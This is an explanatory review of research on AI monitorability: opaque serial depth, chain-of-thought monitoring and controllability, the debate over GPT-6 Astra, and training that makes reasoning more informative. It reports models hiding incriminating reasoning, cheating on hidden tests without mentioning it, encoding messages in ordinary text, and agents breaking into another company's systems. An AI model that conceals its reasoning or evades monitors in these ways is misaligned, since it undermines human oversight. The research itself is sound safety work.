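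Some networks that run recurrently are much shallower than they look. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give the example of Mamba in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Mamba normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation handles the tokens in parallel with only a logarithmic increase in depth. Circuit depth depends on the function, not on how a program runs it, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

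Continuous latent reasoning adds far more depth. Meta's COCONUT feeds the model's final activations back in as the next input instead of first turning them into a token. If nobody can read those activations, each such step adds the depth of a full pass through the layers. If a model could also store activations in a lasting memory and build on them across conversations, its layers, width and text length alone would not set an upper bound on that depth.

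Looped transformers fall in between. The figures for Gemma 3 27B allow a rough estimate of how looping and latent reasoning would affect a model of that size.

| Hypothetical version of Gemma 3 27B | Opaque serial depth | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 62 layers, each run once | 11,662 | 1 |
| 31 layers, each run twice | 11,662 | 1 |
| 62 layers, half of them run twice | 17,467 | 1.5 |
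| 62 layers and 100 unwritten reasoning steps | about 1,170,000 | 100 |

Running half of the layers a second time adds 5,805 to the depth, if they include half of each kind. A developer can instead use looping to save parameters without adding depth, as the second row shows.

Small details of a looped design can greatly affect its depth. Huginn's developers also proposed a variant that shares stored keys and values between passes, so the first pass at a new word could read what the last pass computed at an earlier word. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this variant's depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

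### What the extra computation gains

Looping improves a model of a given size, but the extra passes cost as much computation as extra layers would. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the tradeoff with 116 small models. Every model ran 20 layers in total, but some ran a block of shared layers two, four or eight times. The researchers gave each model an effective number of parameters,

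$$N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the weights outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those inside it, and $r$ is the number of passes. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would achieve nothing. The best fit was 0.46. Four passes therefore make the looped weights worth about 1.9 times their number, at four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

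Looping a model's layers seems to help more with reasoning than with knowledge. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites earlier work in which looped models matched ordinary models of the same depth on reasoning tasks but did much worse at memorisation. This makes sense if repeating layers adds steps but no more room to store facts.

*Loop the Loopies!* reports that Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, beat a standard model with 30 billion after the same training time. Loopie's layers do about 42 per cent more arithmetic per token, but it needs less memory for activations and so makes better use of the hardware. It runs each of its 27 layers twice, for 54 layer executions against the standard model's 48, so its gains required little extra opaque depth.

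Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the written text and added a hidden channel beside it. Their model still chooses a token at each step, but it also sends its top-layer activations back to the bottom. The next input is

$$(W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ holds the previous top-layer activations and $e_t$ is the vector for the token the model has just written. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden vector gets through. The extra work at each step is less than 1 per cent of a forward pass, one trip through the layers.

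The researchers trained billion-parameter models and compared them with ordinary transformers after instruction tuning. One full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 71.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. The ordinary transformer solved 68.4 per cent after the same amount of training data and 70.1 per cent after a trillion tokens. On harder mathematics problems, the full-bandwidth model scored 45.4 per cent against its ordinary counterpart's 46.4, but its score rose to 48.4 when it first processed the question twice. Training it also took 28 per cent more computation than a single pass over the same tokens, so the design saves training data more clearly than it saves computation.

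Wang and colleagues say that their design doesn't change the serial depth of decoding as it scales. This is true if depth is counted along paths that include written tokens, since an ordinary transformer that writes $T$ tokens also runs through its layers $T$ times. But each of those runs ends in a readable token, while the new design has a hidden channel that carries information between runs without passing through the tokens. Over an answer of 420 tokens, their 24-layer model has an opaque path through about 10,000 layer executions. They acknowledge that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor. Before instruction tuning, the model also often wrote shorter reasoning when the hidden channel was on, as one would expect if the channel held some intermediate results.

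One of their experiments suggests that the model used little of this extra depth. The researchers took the text of four finished answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the stored keys and values without repeating every step in sequence. Three passes, each processing all positions at once, came within about 1.2 per cent of the originals and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88 per cent of positions. Three sequential passes through the layers could therefore closely approximate the result of about 420. But four answers from a small model are weak evidence, and reinforcement learning might teach a larger model to use the channel more.

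### One model, two depths

Text diffusion models show how much the measure depends on which nodes count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, begins with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. Each vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

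*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on DiffusionGemma's depth under two assumptions. If the states between steps are opaque, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are interpretable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The larger figure assumes DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, so about a third of that figure would be more typical.

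To test whether the intermediate states were interpretable, the researchers removed from each vector every word with a probability below 3 per cent. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85 per cent of the remaining words were recognisable guesses, which matched or resembled a word at or near the same position in the final text. On a set of monitorability tests, monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But those tests involved long outputs, which DiffusionGemma writes in blocks from left to right, much as an ordinary model writes tokens.

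Even if every intermediate state is readable, it can be hard to tell how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones, and to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. The finished text therefore didn't show the digit on which the later terms depended.

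Their figures also give the 26B mixture-of-experts model in the Gemma 4 family, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token, a bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the dense 31B model. This casts doubt on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. They had calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such design, but it had only 28 layers and they evaluated it on a text of 512 tokens.

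### Who decides what is interpretable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways of deciding whether a node is interpretable. The first is to test whether someone who sees only that node can answer questions about the model's reasoning, ideally including questions chosen to be difficult. The second is to look at what training optimised the node for. If training mostly taught the model to imitate human text there, the contents should mean roughly what a human reader would take them to mean. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument because it rewards text for helping the model to succeed, whether or not a person can follow it. One check is to paraphrase the chain of thought. If the model still performs as well, it probably wasn't relying on meanings hidden in the exact wording.

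Researchers can disagree about what meets these criteria. In some experimental models, each reasoning step passes on a mixture of several possible tokens instead of a single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as interpretable because it still consists of ordinary tokens and training hasn't changed, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pretraining didn't include such mixtures. If a model reasoned this way for 100 steps, their estimates of how much it can compute between interpretable points would differ by a factor of about 100.

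Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a stricter rule that an analyst can apply before training starts. They count a node as an interpretable break in the path only if it is "natural-language-rooted". Pretraining must have taught the model to produce prose, code, images or other human-understandable material at that node. The node may output only tokens from the original vocabulary, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings. The developer also must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, or trained it by sending gradients back through them.

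They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. By this rule, COCONUT and the full-bandwidth transformer are deep. DiffusionGemma is too, despite the evidence that its intermediate states are largely readable. Sheffield and colleagues consider that kind of evidence worthwhile but expect interpretability tools to become less effective as models grow. The rule would also count a model as deep if it translated its activations into paragraphs of English and back at every step. The paragraphs might look readable, but they don't count as a break because training would have shaped them to carry activations.

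Sheffield and colleagues also use different rules for circuits, allowing a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and a circuit to have up to $10^{26}$ gates. Multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the products and setting a negative result to zero therefore takes one step, compared with three under Google DeepMind's rules. The bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 by the new method and 4,490 by the old one. Most of the difference comes from the normalisation steps, which the old method adds to the path one after another and the new method runs largely in parallel with the rest of the layer. Only a small part comes from the gates. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator, which misses some simplifications, gives 5,728. None of these figures means much alone, and comparisons between models are valid only if they use the same method.

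### Slow growth so far

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, NLS depth is roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed figure. The formula also explains why NLS depth closely tracks the number of layers across the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined. Width and text length enter only through their logarithms.

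They found that NLS depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. No open model that reasons in written text has an NLS depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers keep dividing it in the usual way between larger models and more data, depth should grow by about 22 per cent a year. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about two years to match the effect of running half the layers twice, and about 23 years to match 100 unwritten reasoning steps.

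Kimi-K3 is unusually deep for its number of layers because some of its attention works more like a recurrent network, which mildly concerns Sheffield and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also unusually deep, because it runs two rounds of repeatedly rescaling a table of 16 numbers in each of its 61 layers. Each round adds 100 steps, for 12,200 in all. The procedure has no learned weights, so it can't contain hidden reasoning, and the researchers treat this result as a flaw in their definition of depth.

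### What the bound can and cannot rule out

An upper bound on the length of an opaque calculation is more informative when it is low, because it rules out any longer chain of steps. A high bound doesn't show that the model performs a long calculation, and the layer-skipping tests described earlier suggest that many ordinary transformers leave much of their depth unused.

How reassuring that is depends on how many steps dangerous reasoning would need, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical results that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems need more depth than shallow circuits have, including planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. But these results describe how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so they don't establish whether 11,662 steps are enough to plan a particular act of sabotage. A model can also consider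 a huge number of possibilities in parallel without adding depth.

Most effects of fine-tuning don't change the figure either. If reinforcement learning makes a model's chain of thought unreadable, the model's NLS depth stays the same, because its tokens still come from the original vocabulary. The depth also stays the same if a developer trains a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several lines. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that depended on the finished text couldn't be calculated before training. The drawback is that two models with the same design always get the same score, even if far more of one model's reasoning is missing from its text. A shallow model might also learn techniques from a deep one through distillation, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose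 when they train on the output of deep models.

If models that already reason in long hidden chains began exchanging activations instead of writing to each other in English, monitors could no longer read their conversation, but the longest path might hardly change. For this case, Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

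### Should developers report it?

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their strongest models and to let outsiders verify it. The request covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research wants prototypes included because outside researchers need to keep up with new designs, and because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it.

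Companies could state their models' depth without revealing their designs by giving it as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. An outside evaluator could check the claim by interviewing employees. Redwood Research also wants companies to test directly whether their models can carry out forbidden tasks without revealing them in the chain of thought, and to publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability.

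OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has already made roughly this kind of statement in response to concerns about GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues report him as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't work out the depth from this because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. A multiple of Gemma 3 27B's depth would be easier to interpret.

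*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead asks developers to measure the chain of thought itself. They would give outside researchers access to it and report how natural and faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitors. None of the three companies it examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports all four. Unlike a depth bound, these indicators could reveal changes caused by fine-tuning, but a developer can measure them only once it has a trained model.

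## Do more capable models show less of their reasoning?

Opaque serial depth limits what a model could compute between written words. Longer training doesn't change that limit, but it does change how much the model achieves within it, and therefore how much reasoning the model can leave out of its text. The evidence on this was fairly reassuring in 2025 and much less so by the end of 2026, though researchers still disagree about the causes.

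Much of the reassurance came from *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which OpenAI researchers tested whether a monitor, itself a language model, could learn about another model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. In some tests they changed the model's prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor had to tell whether the change had affected the answer. In others it had to identify how the model had reached its answer, or whether the output had some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is the product of two rates:

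$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale the company then used, had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, and a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly. The source of a capability therefore matters, because a model that does better by writing more gives a monitor more to read, while one that does better through pretraining may need to write less.

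### Better prediction, less need to write

OpenAI followed this up in November 2026 with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Besides no-CoT capability, the paper uses a second indirect measure, CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, while still solving the problem. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep something out of it.

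Models had higher no-CoT capability when their base model, the version before any fine-tuning, had lower perplexity. Some architectural changes also raised no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

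The perplexity result is the most awkward for developers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lowering it is what pretraining is for.

A likely reason for the link is that human text often gives a result without the working. Suppose a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408". A model that gives "408" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61 on that token, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The model can't write out intermediate steps before predicting the answer, so to lower the loss it has to memorise the answer or do the multiplication in its layers. The same applies to the next move in a recorded chess game or the printed output of a program. Once a model predicts the easy tokens almost perfectly, more of the remaining improvement has to come from tokens like these.

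In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to fine-tuned models that are more capable without a chain of thought (no-CoT). draganover asks all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizon, which is roughly the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without a chain of thought. OpenAI already has. A correlation across successive models can't isolate perplexity as the cause, since newer models also differ in size, data and design. But a developer usually makes these changes together, so perplexity may still predict the next model's no-CoT capability even if it doesn't fully explain it.

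Suppose, as a simplified example, that a task takes 12 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A model that can do three steps in one pass through its layers has to write down three intermediate results before it can answer. If it can do six, it has to write down only one, and if it can do all 12, it can answer straight away. A monitor therefore has less evidence of how the more capable model reached its answer, even without any attempt at concealment.

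No-CoT capability measures only how much reasoning a model could leave out of its chain of thought. A model may still write out steps that it could have done silently. People also give stronger models harder tasks, which may need just as much written reasoning as before. The main concern is harmful plans that are simple enough for the model to work out silently. The number of such plans grows with no-CoT capability, regardless of how long the average chain of thought is.

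### Can reinforcement learning teach control?

OpenAI's results on reinforcement learning changed within a few months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought. Larger models had more control, but further training after pretraining reduced it. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase this control.

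Both can be true, because they concern different models and training runs. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long LessWrong essay, quotes Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that controllability had risen during the reinforcement learning of GPT-6 Astra, which had not happened with earlier models. Korbak added that, across a few generations of models, controllability was strongly correlated with capability without a chain of thought. If so, the two measures may partly reflect the same ability, and they would not be fully independent warnings.

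OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by not grading the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to keep misaligned ideas out of its written reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chains of thought from users, partly so that the company would never come under pressure to make them presentable.

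Pachocki says this separation is getting harder to maintain. Newer models mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. A model that learns to adjust its messages to a reader may apply the same skill to its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Chain-of-thought monitoring is also weakening, he says, because models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and because better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

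The finding on model-generated data suggests that training on another model's text can also raise controllability, even when the developer follows the rule and grades no chain of thought. One possible mechanism is imitation. If the text contains reasoning that follows instructions about its style or content, a model trained on it could learn to do the same.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

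OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, has a separate section on tests in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI used three kinds of monitor, which had access to the chain of thought, the model's actions and outputs, or everything. By default, Astra's chain of thought revealed less than Sol's, largely because it was shorter. Monitors with access only to Astra's actions worked better than they had on earlier models.

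Astra's monitorability fell mainly on tests involving destructive actions, on health questions, and on SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. On some other tests, it stayed almost perfect or closely matched Sol's. The essay suggests that Astra shows less of its reasoning where that reasoning could count against it. It also offers a simpler explanation, that monitorability falls on tasks the model can do without writing much.

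Controllability rose sharply. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to the essay, AISI also estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon in mathematics at about 30 minutes, while its general capabilities suggested five to nine minutes. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because some test problems could have been in Astra's training data. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that an independent review found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret".

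The argument became heated when The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He accepted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited, but he worried mainly that OpenAI or its competitors would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. He had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, made a similar point about scaling. Alex Mallen objected that outsiders could no longer easily tell whether OpenAI was being safe.

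Within hours, Pachocki gave an assurance that depth, explicitly including Astra's, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race toward models that can't be monitored. He also conceded that monitorability was declining, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability.

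A factor of two is only about what ordinary scaling would produce. Sheffield and colleagues expect such scaling to increase depth by 22 per cent a year, which would double it between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 2026 without any looping. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra need not be deeper than a conventional model of its generation. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had said the report would be very bad if true, welcomed the clarification and described the increase in opaque serial depth as minor.

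The reply settles the question of depth better than that of monitorability. Two models with the same depth can differ greatly in what they can do without writing out their reasoning, and Astra's test results are worrying whatever its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general capability can't account for the whole decline, mainly because the drop was larger than earlier trends implied, nobody seems to have predicted it, and controllability had previously fallen with more reinforcement learning. These are grounds for suspecting some other cause, but they don't identify it. The possible causes listed in the essay include recurrent depth, a change in the training data and accidental training on the chain of thought. OpenAI maintains that recurrent depth had little effect.

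The essay also notes that it would be worse if OpenAI were right, because a developer can drop a looped design or correct a training mistake but can't easily give up the pretraining improvements that make the model useful.

When a model is harder to monitor, its other safety results are also harder to interpret. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of those cases. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40, the number of flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. Monitors that read actions perform better, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the number of flags alone can't rule it out.

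In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make leading models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### When training penalises the text

A chain of thought can also become less informative without any increase in capability. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them, and someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

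A developer can apply this kind of pressure by accident, and it doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI mistakenly graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern about risk that the incident would otherwise have caused. This case is a poor guide to others, because the outcome probably depends on what the grader rewards and how often.

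The evidence from Anthropic's models is less direct. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Claude models used to have much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's did, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. The Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable class, usually have more control than its Opus models, as one would expect if control grows with capability. But on one version of the test, the early Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1.

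### Training a model to show more

In OpenAI's test of whether monitors could detect cheating, prompting Astra to make its reasoning less monitorable had an effect, but prompting it to make its reasoning more monitorable did not. Training may work better. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. As the title suggests, monitorability can improve during this training even though it isn't rewarded.

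Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to help produce a good answer, so it may lack information that only a monitor needs. They therefore reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use no monitor or labels, because rewarding the model whenever a monitor reads it correctly could teach the model to satisfy that particular monitor.

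For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought. Output $o_i$ follows chain number $i$, which earns the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n},$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to output $o_i$ after chain number $k$, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is on average after all of them.

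Suppose the output is the single token "yes" and there are four chains of thought. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after the first, which is the one that actually preceded it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward for the first chain of thought is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "yes" had the same probability after all four, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing new about the answer from reading the chain of thought.

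The model could raise this reward by using a private code, in which an innocent-looking phrase signals a particular output. To discourage this, the method penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. It also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains of thought, so training concentrates on the rest.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains of thought, which made them less complete. A judge model rated their coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two. On difficult science questions, this training lowered the score from 3.794 to 3.480. The researchers then applied their method, again using science questions, and also tested the model on other subjects.

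| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, the model recovered 56.3 per cent of the loss and gave up about a fifth of the savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 23.6 per cent of the loss and gave up 27.5 per cent of the savings, which is no better than partly undoing the compression. The changes are also small in absolute terms, since the recovery on the science questions raised the score by only about 0.18 points. Performance on the other two tests held steady or improved.

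In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues started from a much less informative chain of thought. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct until it often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, with no sign of this in its reasoning. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of these cases. After they trained the model with the new method, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. When they instead rewarded longer reasoning, the chains of thought had almost the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the gain.

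Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of the programs that cheated, but it also wrongly flagged 20.1 per cent of the rest. This version would score higher on OpenAI's g-mean² measure, at 0.44 against 0.36. Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty, which makes sense if cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 programs cheated, the monitor would raise about 37 false alarms with the penalty and about 191 without it. The model trained with the penalty also wrote far more programs that really worked.

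That last result shows why a gain in monitorability can be ambiguous. A model may reveal what it was already doing, or it may switch to a different behaviour that is easier to describe. Anwar and colleagues call these revelation and replacement, and their objective doesn't favour either. Replacement is welcome if the model stops cheating, but it is little evidence of whether the model would disclose the cheating that remains.

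The method also helped with models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict both from the chain of thought and from probes on the activations. Making the chain of thought more informative seems to have made the models' internal states easier to read too, at least for predicting unsafe behaviour.

A chain of thought could satisfy this reward by merely stating the answer, which would predict the output perfectly without showing any of the work. In the compression experiment, the judge's coverage ratings rose, so the model did more than state the answer. The method makes a model more likely to write down reasoning it could have left out, but the model can still reason silently. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a model with as much no-CoT capability as Astra.

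## Are the features of stronger models harder for people to recognise?

When a model leaves steps out of its written reasoning, researchers have to study its activations to find out how it reached an answer. The activations are useful for this only if people can recognise the features in them. This is easiest to test with image models, because anyone can look at nine photographs and say what they have in common.

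### Early tests on image models

Network Dissection, an early comparison from 2017, needed people only to label images beforehand. David Bau and colleagues took four convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters over them, and checked where in each image every unit fired. If that region overlapped enough with one that people had labelled "dog", the unit counted as a dog detector. The networks with the most detectors ranked as the most interpretable. Colin and colleagues point out that this method misses any concept outside its list of labels. A unit that fires on the gap between two objects would not count as a detector if nobody had labelled gaps, even if a person would recognise the pattern immediately.

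Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested people's understanding directly in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Participants saw some images that made a unit fire strongly and some that made it fire weakly, then picked which of two new images would also make it fire strongly. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets gave more interpretable units. No model beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest models seemed to do worse. The researchers took this as a hint that modern models sacrifice interpretability for accuracy, but comparing existing models can test the correlation claim and not the tradeoff claim.

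Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the test that lets participants answer by elimination. If the images that barely activate a unit show corn, and one of the two new images also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects.

To see how much this mattered, they repeated the test with two of the nine models, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer). They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32.

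In the original study, ResNet-50 looked slightly more interpretable than ViT-B/32, at 83 per cent against 80. But ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27 above its own, which reverses the ranking. I wouldn't put much weight on the new order, since each baseline has a margin of error of about two points. More importantly, the baselines differ between models, which makes the raw scores of all nine hard to compare.

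### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then built two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer, and used them on six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

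Single neurons often respond to several concepts, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's final representation and tested the SAE's features. They used the same 559 photographs for every model and chose the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph. Participants therefore judged features that played comparable roles in each model.

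In the localizability task, described earlier, participants click where they expect a feature to fire in a new photograph. Let $p$ be the fraction of the photograph where the feature fires no more strongly than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the fraction where it fires no more strongly than average. A click on an above-average spot scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu},$$

and a similar formula gives below-average clicks a score between 0 and 0.5. Suppose a participant clicks at the 90th percentile for two features. One is concentrated in a small area, so 80 per cent of the photograph is below average, and the click scores 0.75. The other is more spread out, with 60 per cent below average, and the click scores 0.875. The formula thus takes into account how much of the photograph would have counted as a good guess.

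In the semanticity task, participants describe the feature in a few words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the image regions where the feature fires most strongly, as measured by a version of CLIP. Plausibility scores run from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a mismatched description gets about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. CLIP is also one of the six models under test, which could have biased the plausibility scores, but six other image-and-text models gave similar results.

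The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives localizability out of 100.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
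| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scores higher than all four foundation models on all three measures of interpretability, although they are about the same size. Even the smaller ViT-S scores slightly higher than any of them. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and agreed on them least.

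### Does capability explain the gap?

Colin and colleagues reject greater capability as the explanation for the foundation models' results, although these models are better at classifying images. DINOv2 and SigLIP classify images about as accurately as CLIP but score roughly eight points lower on localizability. Across the six models, none of the three measures correlated significantly with performance at classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions or grouping the parts of an object.

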